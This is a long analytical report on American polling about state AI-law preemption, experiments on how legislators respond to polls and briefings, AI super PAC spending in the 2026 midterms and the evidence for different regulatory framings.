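When Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, showed interest in adding preemption to the annual defence bill in November 2025, the Institute for Family Studies went back to YouGov and asked about adding a provision to "a military spending bill". This time 57 per cent opposed it, 19 per cent supported it and 24 per cent were unsure, according to the institute's *Poll*. The institute released the result through a press-release service on 21 November, and the National Law Review's *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose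 Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reproduced the release with its charts. The institute's summary said that majorities in every demographic group opposed preemption. Among Trump voters, the group that mattered most to Scalise, 43 per cent opposed it, which was short of a majority, while 25 per cent supported it and 32 per cent were unsure.

Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, and Trump then issued his order against state AI laws. The institute turned to the states, surveying nearly 6,200 people for a report on the country as a whole and six states, including Utah. In *Utah Poll*, Toscano and Bailey told lawmakers that if they passed strict AI rules, they could "rest assured that Utahns are with them". Doug Fiefia's HB 286 stalled anyway. The position the polls supported had won twice in 2025, but polling did not protect the Utah bill from White House opposition.

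### The same policy with opposite majorities

Industry polls on preemption showed the reverse. The table compares TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) and the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey. Morning Consult ran the first two less than a month apart, so the choice of polling company can't explain the difference between them.

| Poll | Options | "Not sure" offered? | Result |
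|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 | A single national development policy, or "50 individual states mandating their own" | No | National policy 71%, states 29% |
| Tech Oversight, December 2025 | States able to pass laws for "local needs and concerns", or prohibited from doing so to spare companies a patchwork | Yes | States 57%, prohibited 24%, not sure 18% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | States may regulate, may regulate until Congress passes a law, or may not regulate | Yes | May 20%, until Congress acts 50%, may not 16%, not sure 14% |

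TechNet's question doesn't mention that a national policy would cancel state laws. Someone who wants federal rules but would let states add their own would have to choose the first option, and TechNet would count her as a supporter of its position. Tech Oversight says that states would be "prohibited". Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) separated support for federal rules from support for cancelling state laws, and found that 53 per cent wanted a minimum federal standard that states could exceed, while 34 per cent wanted a single standard.

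The other option in TechNet's poll question describes fifty states each "mandating" something, which sounds chaotic. The question had no "not sure" option, so people without a view had to choose an answer, and most of them probably chose the one that sounded more orderly.

Earlier questions also mattered in both polls. Before the choice, TechNet's respondents were asked whether China might be winning the AI race. Tech Oversight's respondents were asked whether AI would destroy jobs and expose young people to harmful content, and what they thought of Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman.

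TechNet then gave respondents a series of statements, most of them about the burden of conflicting state laws, and asked the question again. Support for a national policy rose from 71 to 75 per cent. In June 2025 the same method had raised it from 71 to 76 per cent (TechNet, *National AI Attitudes Survey*, 2025). The increases are small, which suggests that the high support came mostly from the choice of options. TechNet publicised the higher figure both times. Its president, Moore (2025), wrote in an opinion article that 76 per cent of voters supported a single national policy, and presented this as a message from the public to Congress.

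Either side can use the AI Policy Institute's figures. The institute adds the first two answers and reports that 70 per cent want states to keep some authority, at least for now. A TechNet lobbyist could just as accurately add the last two and say that 66 per cent would let Congress end state regulation once it passed its own law. Most voters seem to want national rules and don't want states stopped before those rules exist. That is close to Blackburn's position in 2025, and it leaves open whether states should be able to go further afterwards.

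Naming a politician also changes answers. Demand Progress asked whether people would be more or less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported blocking state AI laws. Among Democrats, 28 per cent said more likely and 47 per cent less likely. The group then told Democrats that the bill came mainly from Trump and some Republicans, and asked about a Democratic member who supported it. This time, 15 per cent said more likely and 61 per cent less likely. The answer options had changed slightly, but Trump's name probably accounts for much of the shift. The group's press release used the 61 per cent figure.

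On 26 November 2025, YouGov asked 14,928 adults whether they supported or opposed the federal government blocking state AI laws. If the five figures in YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025) follow the company's usual order, from strong support to "not sure", then 34 per cent were in favour, 36 per cent were against and 30 per cent were unsure. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies that month found 57 per cent against. The institute's question mentioned military spending, but that can't fully explain the difference, because its June question didn't mention it and got nearly the same result. The institute polled only people who had voted, who are more likely to hold opinions about Congress.

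The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland uses a fairer design that takes longer. It gives respondents a detailed briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, all of which experts on both sides have reviewed. The method shows what voters might think after hearing a debate, but a legislator facing an election wants to know what they think now.

### What other pollsters find

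Independent polls and safety groups' polls mostly agree on the general question of whether to regulate AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works to keep the United States technologically ahead, so it had little reason to seek that answer. A December 2025 Fox News poll found that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025).

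People can support regulation but disagree on who should do it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 65 per cent of adults, including 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. When it asked who should take the lead, 52 per cent chose the federal government, 15 per cent the states, and a third were unsure.

People are also more worried than hopeful. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The AI Policy Institute put concern at a similar 56 per cent that month. Views are more evenly balanced when a question asks about benefits and harms together. A Quinnipiac poll of April 2025, cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman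 AI*, found that 44 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good and 38 per cent expected more good than harm.

Support for stopping AI development depends on the alternative that pollsters offer. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. In AI Policy Institute polling, 63 per cent chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems over no regulation, but only 21 per cent chose the ban over mandatory standards. The institute also found that support for a ban on local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative came with safety rules. Bernie Sanders can truthfully say that most Americans would support a pause, but many of them would accept the FRONTIER Act instead.

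### High support and low salience

Support for a rule is a poor guide to how many people will vote on the issue. Suppose 80 of every 100 voters in a district favour safety rules, but only three would change their vote over AI, two towards a candidate who supports the rules and one away. The candidate gains a net one vote in a hundred. If her position also leads a hostile super PAC to spend against her, she may well lose more votes than she gains.

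Salience may be low partly because few people feel directly affected. In the Institute for Family Studies' survey, 47 per cent of voters were not worried at all about losing their job to AI within two years, and 27 per cent were fairly or very worried (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). When parents picked their worries for their children's future, 38 per cent chose AI's effect on the children's job prospects, which is already a lot for a subject that most parents had hardly heard of before 2022. It ranked level with the country's political direction, but behind health (51 per cent), crime (50 per cent) and education (47 per cent).

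Other evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. In a Fox News poll in May, 40 per cent of voters called AI regulation extremely urgent and 37 per cent very urgent, but they did not have to weigh it against prices or health care. Questions like the one in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), which has voters choose the country's single biggest issue from a list of 16, are a better measure of priorities. The AI Policy Institute reports that 74 per cent expect AI to become a more important political issue, which suggests that it was not yet a leading issue for them. Pew's results suggest that the share of people who are worried has hardly changed, since 52 per cent were more concerned than excited in 2023 as well.

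All of these surveys came before the public alarm of September 2026. The November exit poll suggests that AI has become more important to voters since then, although the poll combined AI and data centres in one question.

Some groups try to measure the effect on votes directly. Toscano and Stone gave each respondent one hypothetical candidate, with the party and the position on AI chosen at random, and asked whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting companies' liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption badly hurt Republican candidates in the reddest states. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but Toscano and Stone say that people's reports of changing their votes deserve "a grain of salt". The survey also prompts respondents to think about AI, which a real campaign may not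 do. Toscano and Stone's conclusion that no pro-AI position wins votes goes too far, because they also found that Republicans in blue states favoured Republican candidates who supported preemption.

### Do legislators respond to polls?

Legislators often misjudge public opinion. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron's *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018) compared what 3,765 state politicians believed about their constituents' opinions on nine issues with what the constituents thought. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it most. This was probably because conservative citizens had been contacting their representatives more often. On AI, legislators could err in either direction, but an office that hears from companies every week and rarely from voters could easily misjudge what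 voters think.

In the most encouraging experiment, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals before a special legislative session in summer 2008. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents than the ones who received no results. Because the legislators were chosen at random, the proposals' popularity alone can't explain the difference.

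The size of the effect is less certain. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, pointed out that legislators talk to one another, so some who were sent nothing may have learned the results from a colleague. That would shrink the measured difference between the two groups. He estimated that the full effect was nearly twice as large, but in 2016 he reported that a coding error had made some of his results wrong. The original finding is therefore safer for advocates to cite than the doubled estimate, though it rests on one session of one legislature, whose lower house has only 70 seats.

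For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 sitting legislators to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Despite repeated reminders, only 11 per cent opened it, and those who did were no better afterwards at estimating what their constituents thought.

Both results may be right, because the experiments differed. The New Mexico legislators received a few figures about a decision they were about to make, while those in Kalla and Porter's experiment had to look up information that was not tied to a particular vote. Most legislators have no fixed position on a one-off spending proposal, but they have argued for years about the issues in national opinion surveys and think they know what their voters want. The New Mexico experiment also measured votes, while Kalla and Porter's measured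 how accurately legislators estimated public opinion. A legislator can change one vote after reading a letter and still be poor at estimating public opinion in general.

If this explanation is right, polling should help advocates most when it covers an obscure provision, reaches legislators just before a vote and uses figures from their own districts. Preemption in a defence bill fits that description fairly well, but a ban on superintelligence doesn't, because Trump has called the danger a "hoax" and most Republicans now know what their party expects. The New Mexico researchers also had no stake in the governor's proposals, whereas TechNet and Tech Oversight have a stake in the policies they poll on. An aide who receives polls from both groups has good reason to ignore them.

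Advocates could cheaply test whether legislators respond to polling. A group that polls ten districts could randomly choose which members receive their district's results before a committee vote and which receive them after, then compare the votes. Ten members would be too few to prove much, but a state legislature has enough members to try it.

Without such a test, a poll's effect is hard to separate from other influences. Tech Oversight polled the voters of both sponsors of the federal bill, Trahan and Obernolte. By November Trahan had moved towards the floor for state laws that its supporters wanted, but many other groups had also objected to her June draft. Obernolte did not make the same move.

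## Which framings have moved votes in legislatures and elections?

The New Mexico experiment tested whether legislators follow their constituents' opinions, but it gave legislators only figures, not arguments. To compare arguments, researchers have to randomly send different ones to similar legislators. Two political scientists ran such an experiment on AI policy about a year before ChatGPT appeared.

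### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, working with a non-partisan AI think tank, emailed every state legislative office in the United States, more than 7,300 in all. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes six versions of the email, which they assigned at random. The emails contained a story, expert information or, for a control group, only background on the think tank, and each type had one version about technological competition and one about ethics. Schiff and Schiff wrote on a London School of Economics blog that one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial-recognition software.

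The emails also invited legislators to a webinar. The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent relative to the control group, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. If 50 in every 1,000 control offices had engaged, for example, these increases would have brought the number to 64 and 67. The researchers treat expert information and stories as equally effective. Emails about ethics did as well as those about competition with legislators of both parties.

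Advocates who dislike talking about a race with China could apparently have written about a wrongful arrest instead and reached just as many legislators. Schiff's study of Twitter had suggested that the public's moral concern may not reach Congress, but the ethical email may have done just as well because it went straight to legislators' offices.

Engagement does not show how a legislator will vote. An aide can click a link in a second, and a legislator may attend a webinar to prepare her case against regulation. In 2021, few legislators had a public position on AI to defend, and lobbyists had hardly begun to compete for their attention. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond, so the same emails would probably have less effect now that AI is in the news every day. The experiment also did not test most of the framings campaigners now argue about, including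 extinction, children's use of chatbots and unemployment.

### Briefings that changed support for bills

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment in a state legislature that measured support for bills, an outcome closer to a vote. An employee of the Veterans Caucus gave legislators one-on-one briefings on veterans' bills. Adam Zelizer chose at random which bills the briefings covered, then compared support for those bills with support for the rest.

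Legislators were 60 per cent more likely to support a bill that the briefings covered, mostly by cosponsoring it. When the employee pointed out a drafting flaw in one bill, legislators who heard about it were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it.

The briefings presented technical, non-partisan research, so the experiment is evidence about the effect of information, not framing. Zelizer argues that legislators hold back from bills they don't understand, and that a briefing removes some of the uncertainty. The briefings worked mainly on legislators already inclined to support the bill and did not persuade the others. Good framing might increase the number of inclined legislators by making a bill look like something they normally support, but Zelizer did not test this.

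*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) reports experiments on how legislators influence one another. Legislators took far more of their positions from colleagues than earlier studies had suggested, and a colleague's support strengthened the effect of a briefing. Group discussion also seemed to make the coalitions behind bills less partisan. These results fit ControlAI's experience in Britain, where supporters introduced their colleagues to the group.

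AI is a harder subject than veterans' benefits. The briefer had no stake in the bills, whereas a legislator who hears from a safety group will soon hear from a technology company too. The flawed bill is also a warning, because opponents may not need a competing vision of AI if they can point to a badly written definition, as critics of the Sanders–Casar ban have done.

### Votes on AI bills

The real campaigns were not randomized experiments, so each result has several possible causes. The table covers six decisions on AI bills.

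| Decision | Main framing | What else could explain it | Did anyone who changed sides credit the framing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate removes the moratorium, July 2025 (99–1) | States' rights, children, artists | The compromise had collapsed, so a vote for the moratorium gained nothing. | Marsha Blackburn, in part |
| California enacts SB 53, September 2025 | Transparency | The sponsors had dropped liability and audits, and Anthropic supported the bill. | No. Governor Newsom had objected to the earlier bill's requirements. |
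| GUARD Act clears committee, April 2026 (22–0) | Children | The committee had narrowed the age checks. | Nobody is known to have changed sides. |
| Tennessee House passes a combined bill, April 2026 | Children and catastrophic risk | The sponsors had accepted the White House's comments. | No. The White House apparently stopped objecting after the amendments. |
| Illinois enacts SB 315, July 2026 | Accountability of the largest developers | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and other states had acted first. | Nobody is known to have changed sides. |
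| California enacts SB 947, September 2026 | Jobs and human control | The sponsors had dropped advance notice and the rules on hiring. | No. Newsom had objected to the earlier bill's notices. |

In both California cases and in Tennessee, the politician changed position after the bill had changed. Better arguments may have helped, but the deleted clauses are the first place to look for the reason the second attempt succeeded.

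Blackburn came closest to naming a framing as her reason, since she spoke of children and artists when she abandoned the compromise on the moratorium. But she was returning to the position she had held before the compromise, and in between, advocates had given her a legal argument about the exemption, which is closer to one of Zelizer's briefings than to a new framing.

Ted Lieu changed his mind more thoroughly, from doubting the need for a law on frontier models to writing the kill-switch bill. The Hugging Face break-in probably wasn't the reason, because he seems to have drafted the bill before anyone knew who was responsible. It is unclear whether a new argument persuaded him.

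Public anger seems to have moved some Republicans on data centres. Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make Texas the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he said the state would stop issuing new data centre permits, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Ken Paxton, the attorney general and Republican candidate for the Senate, also turned against data centres. Neither man voted on a bill, and both lost in November. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, told voters that his pause was "in name only". Changing position late may have cost Abbott some credibility without winning him much support.

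### The super PACs' results

The two AI super PAC networks had very different records in the midterms. According to NDTV Profit, Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. One of those two candidates, the Mississippi Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith, lost her Senate seat to Scott Colom, according to PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (11 November 2026). The other may have been Aaron Flint, the Republican in Montana's 1st District, where the count was still close the morning after the election. Leading the Future therefore won 41 or 42 races.

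Of the candidates backed by the side favouring light regulation, 85 per cent won, compared with 59 per cent of the other side's, but the difference probably has more to do with which candidates each group chose than with voters' views on regulation. Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the same effect for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A group that spends small sums on near-certain winners gains their goodwill and a high win rate to advertise.

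The AI networks concentrated their spending on the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from election filings that they had spent $50.7 million there, and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The final share may be a little higher, because Leading the Future's allies were still spending in South Carolina when Sledge published on 29 October. Citing Sledge's analysis, HR NEWS (2026) reported that Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October.

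In the close races, party mattered more than either network's money. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a Fortune tally in which most Republicans with support from either network lost. Public First's network spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he then lost in a district that the state had redrawn to favour his party (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Elon Musk gave far more than both networks together. *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that only two of the 40 candidates he had backed with at least $100,000 won.

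Winning candidates also don't always adopt their backers' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after the election. Neither result is much evidence of how voters or legislators respond to an argument for light regulation.

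### What the advertisements said

An election could test a framing if the advertisements used it, but the best-documented attack of the cycle was hardly about AI policy. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes Leading the Future's advertisements against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The group criticised him for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, for taking donations from its employees, and for accepting help from rival super PACs. It seems to have expected Democratic voters to dislike a candidate's links to technology companies more than his wish to regulate them.

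One advertisement openly defended AI. The conservative group Alliance for a Better Future ran it in Kansas in support of the Republican senator Roger Marshall, warning that politicians like Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate AI "for their benefit". Marshall lost, but the AI money in that race came to only $81,000, far too little to blame the message for his defeat.

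Scripps News found that Leading the Future's money had paid for television advertisements, text messages and mailers in 36 House and Senate races. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that the group's strategist, Zac Moffatt, described its candidates as "pro-innovation" and said they understood the need for one national framework on AI. That is the group's explanation to the press, and it can use a different message in its advertisements to voters. To measure whether the spending helped a framing succeed, a researcher would need to sort the advertisements by whether they mentioned AI.

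Candidates on the other side were often more direct. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, Annie Andrews called the Republican senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and won, although super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Graham. Andrews also campaigned on protecting children online and on phone-free schools, so even voters who chose her because of technology might have had different reasons. In his victory speech in Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff mocked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction. Combining extinction with an attack on the rich may make it easier for a mainstream Democrat to mention, but Ossoff had just won decisively and was not taking a risk.

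### The defeat of Alex Bores

Bores made AI safety the centre of his campaign in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, so the race is the nearest thing to an electoral test of that message. He promised compulsory reporting and independent testing for frontier models, and possibly a kill switch. He lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, by 39 per cent to 35.

Bores lost even though safety-minded groups spent more than $19 million for him, including over $13 million from Public First's network, while Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. But Lasher had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and Governor Kathy Hochul, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31 per cent by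 the day before the vote.

Some observers think the attacks helped Bores by making him famous as the industry's enemy. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The attacks may have helped him, since his chances rose after they began, but any expensive campaign would have made him better known.

The race is a poor test of the safety message because voters who wanted more regulation could choose either man. According to Stan, Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and he supported a national moratorium on data-centre construction. In his victory speech he said he would take no cues from either of the "two big AI companies" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. The result therefore can't show that voters rejected regulation or that the industry frightened anyone away from supporting it.

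The attack may still have deterred some politicians, which was presumably its purpose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress are now much more afraid of opposing voters than of the industry's money, though he works for a progressive group and would like this to be true. Donors show some sign of agreeing with him. OpenAI's Greg Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after the Bores race, amid protests from his company's staff, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

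### The exit poll

The 56 per cent in NBC's exit poll combines 23 per cent of voters who called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 per cent who called it a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the issue as data centres, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes it more fully as AI and data centres together.

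A question that combines two issues can't show which one voters meant. It also doesn't record whether they were for or against, so someone who wanted a data centre in her town for the tax revenue could have called it a major factor.

In an August survey of 1,000 adults, those who opposed data centres explained why in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Some people may have changed their minds after the alarm of September, but in August objections to data centres were mostly local and environmental.

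In the same survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. The researchers suggest that the issue may have hurt Republicans. The link could also run the other way, because voters who had already chosen a Democrat may have picked up the candidate's view of data centres during the campaign. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area but still mostly voted Republican.

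The Democratic wave makes it even harder to credit any one argument. Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine in the Senate, in a year when voters were unhappy about the economy and Trump. Manny Rutinel is the best example of a candidate who ran on regulating AI and won a competitive district. He had championed Colorado's AI law, made that central to his campaign, and unseated a Republican congressman. But dozens of Democrats who ran on other issues also beat Republicans that night.

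A fairer comparison would pair similar districts where one Democrat campaigned on AI and the other did not, then measure how each did relative to the party's usual result there. The local ballot measures avoid the problem because people voted on the limits themselves, not on a candidate with a party label. Voters chose limits in 40 of 41 cases. This is the strongest electoral evidence for any argument connected with AI, though the measures concerned buildings.

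Greta Joynes, a Republican strategist who lobbies on technology, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated where the party most needed it to. She didn't compare it with another message, but her view is notable because her side had relied on that argument. It also fits the polls in which most people preferred careful development to speed.

### The evidence for each framing

The table rates the evidence that each framing moves people towards rules on AI. "Strong" means a fair comparison or a direct vote supports the claim. "Moderate" means the results favour it but have another plausible explanation or predate ChatGPT. "Weak" means there are only a handful of cases or the results point the other way. The ratings are judgements. The votes column counts laws and ballot measures as well as votes in Congress.

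| Framing | Public response | Legislator engagement | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Weak: last in both message tests | Moderate: nearly half of the British politicians ControlAI briefed signed its statement, with no comparison group | None: no law rests mainly on this argument |
| Weapons and hacking | Moderate: average overall, best among Trump voters | Moderate: sponsors from both parties, some of them for bills that require little | Weak: state laws on catastrophic risk, which industry support or concessions could also explain |
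| American leadership | Weak: most voters prefer care to speed | Moderate: emails about competition did as well as those about ethics in 2021 | Weak: politicians use it against strict rules as often as for mild ones |
| Ethics and discrimination | Weak: inequality messages scored below average | Moderate: the same 2021 experiment, with equal results in both parties | Weak: Colorado passed a discrimination law and then replaced it |
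| Children | Strong: near the top in the American test, whatever the wording | Moderate: senators from left and right sponsored the GUARD Act, but nobody has compared it with another argument | Moderate: chatbot laws in many states, with little effect on frontier models |
| Jobs and creative work | Strong: first in the American test and second in the British trial, though few people saw their own job as a political matter | Weak: bills mostly to collect data | Moderate for artists' voices, weak for jobs: SB 947 passed only after cuts |
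| Big Tech and data centres | Strong on data centres: large majorities oppose one nearby | Moderate: Texas Republicans reversed their position on permits | Strong for local limits on data centres, none for rules on frontier models |
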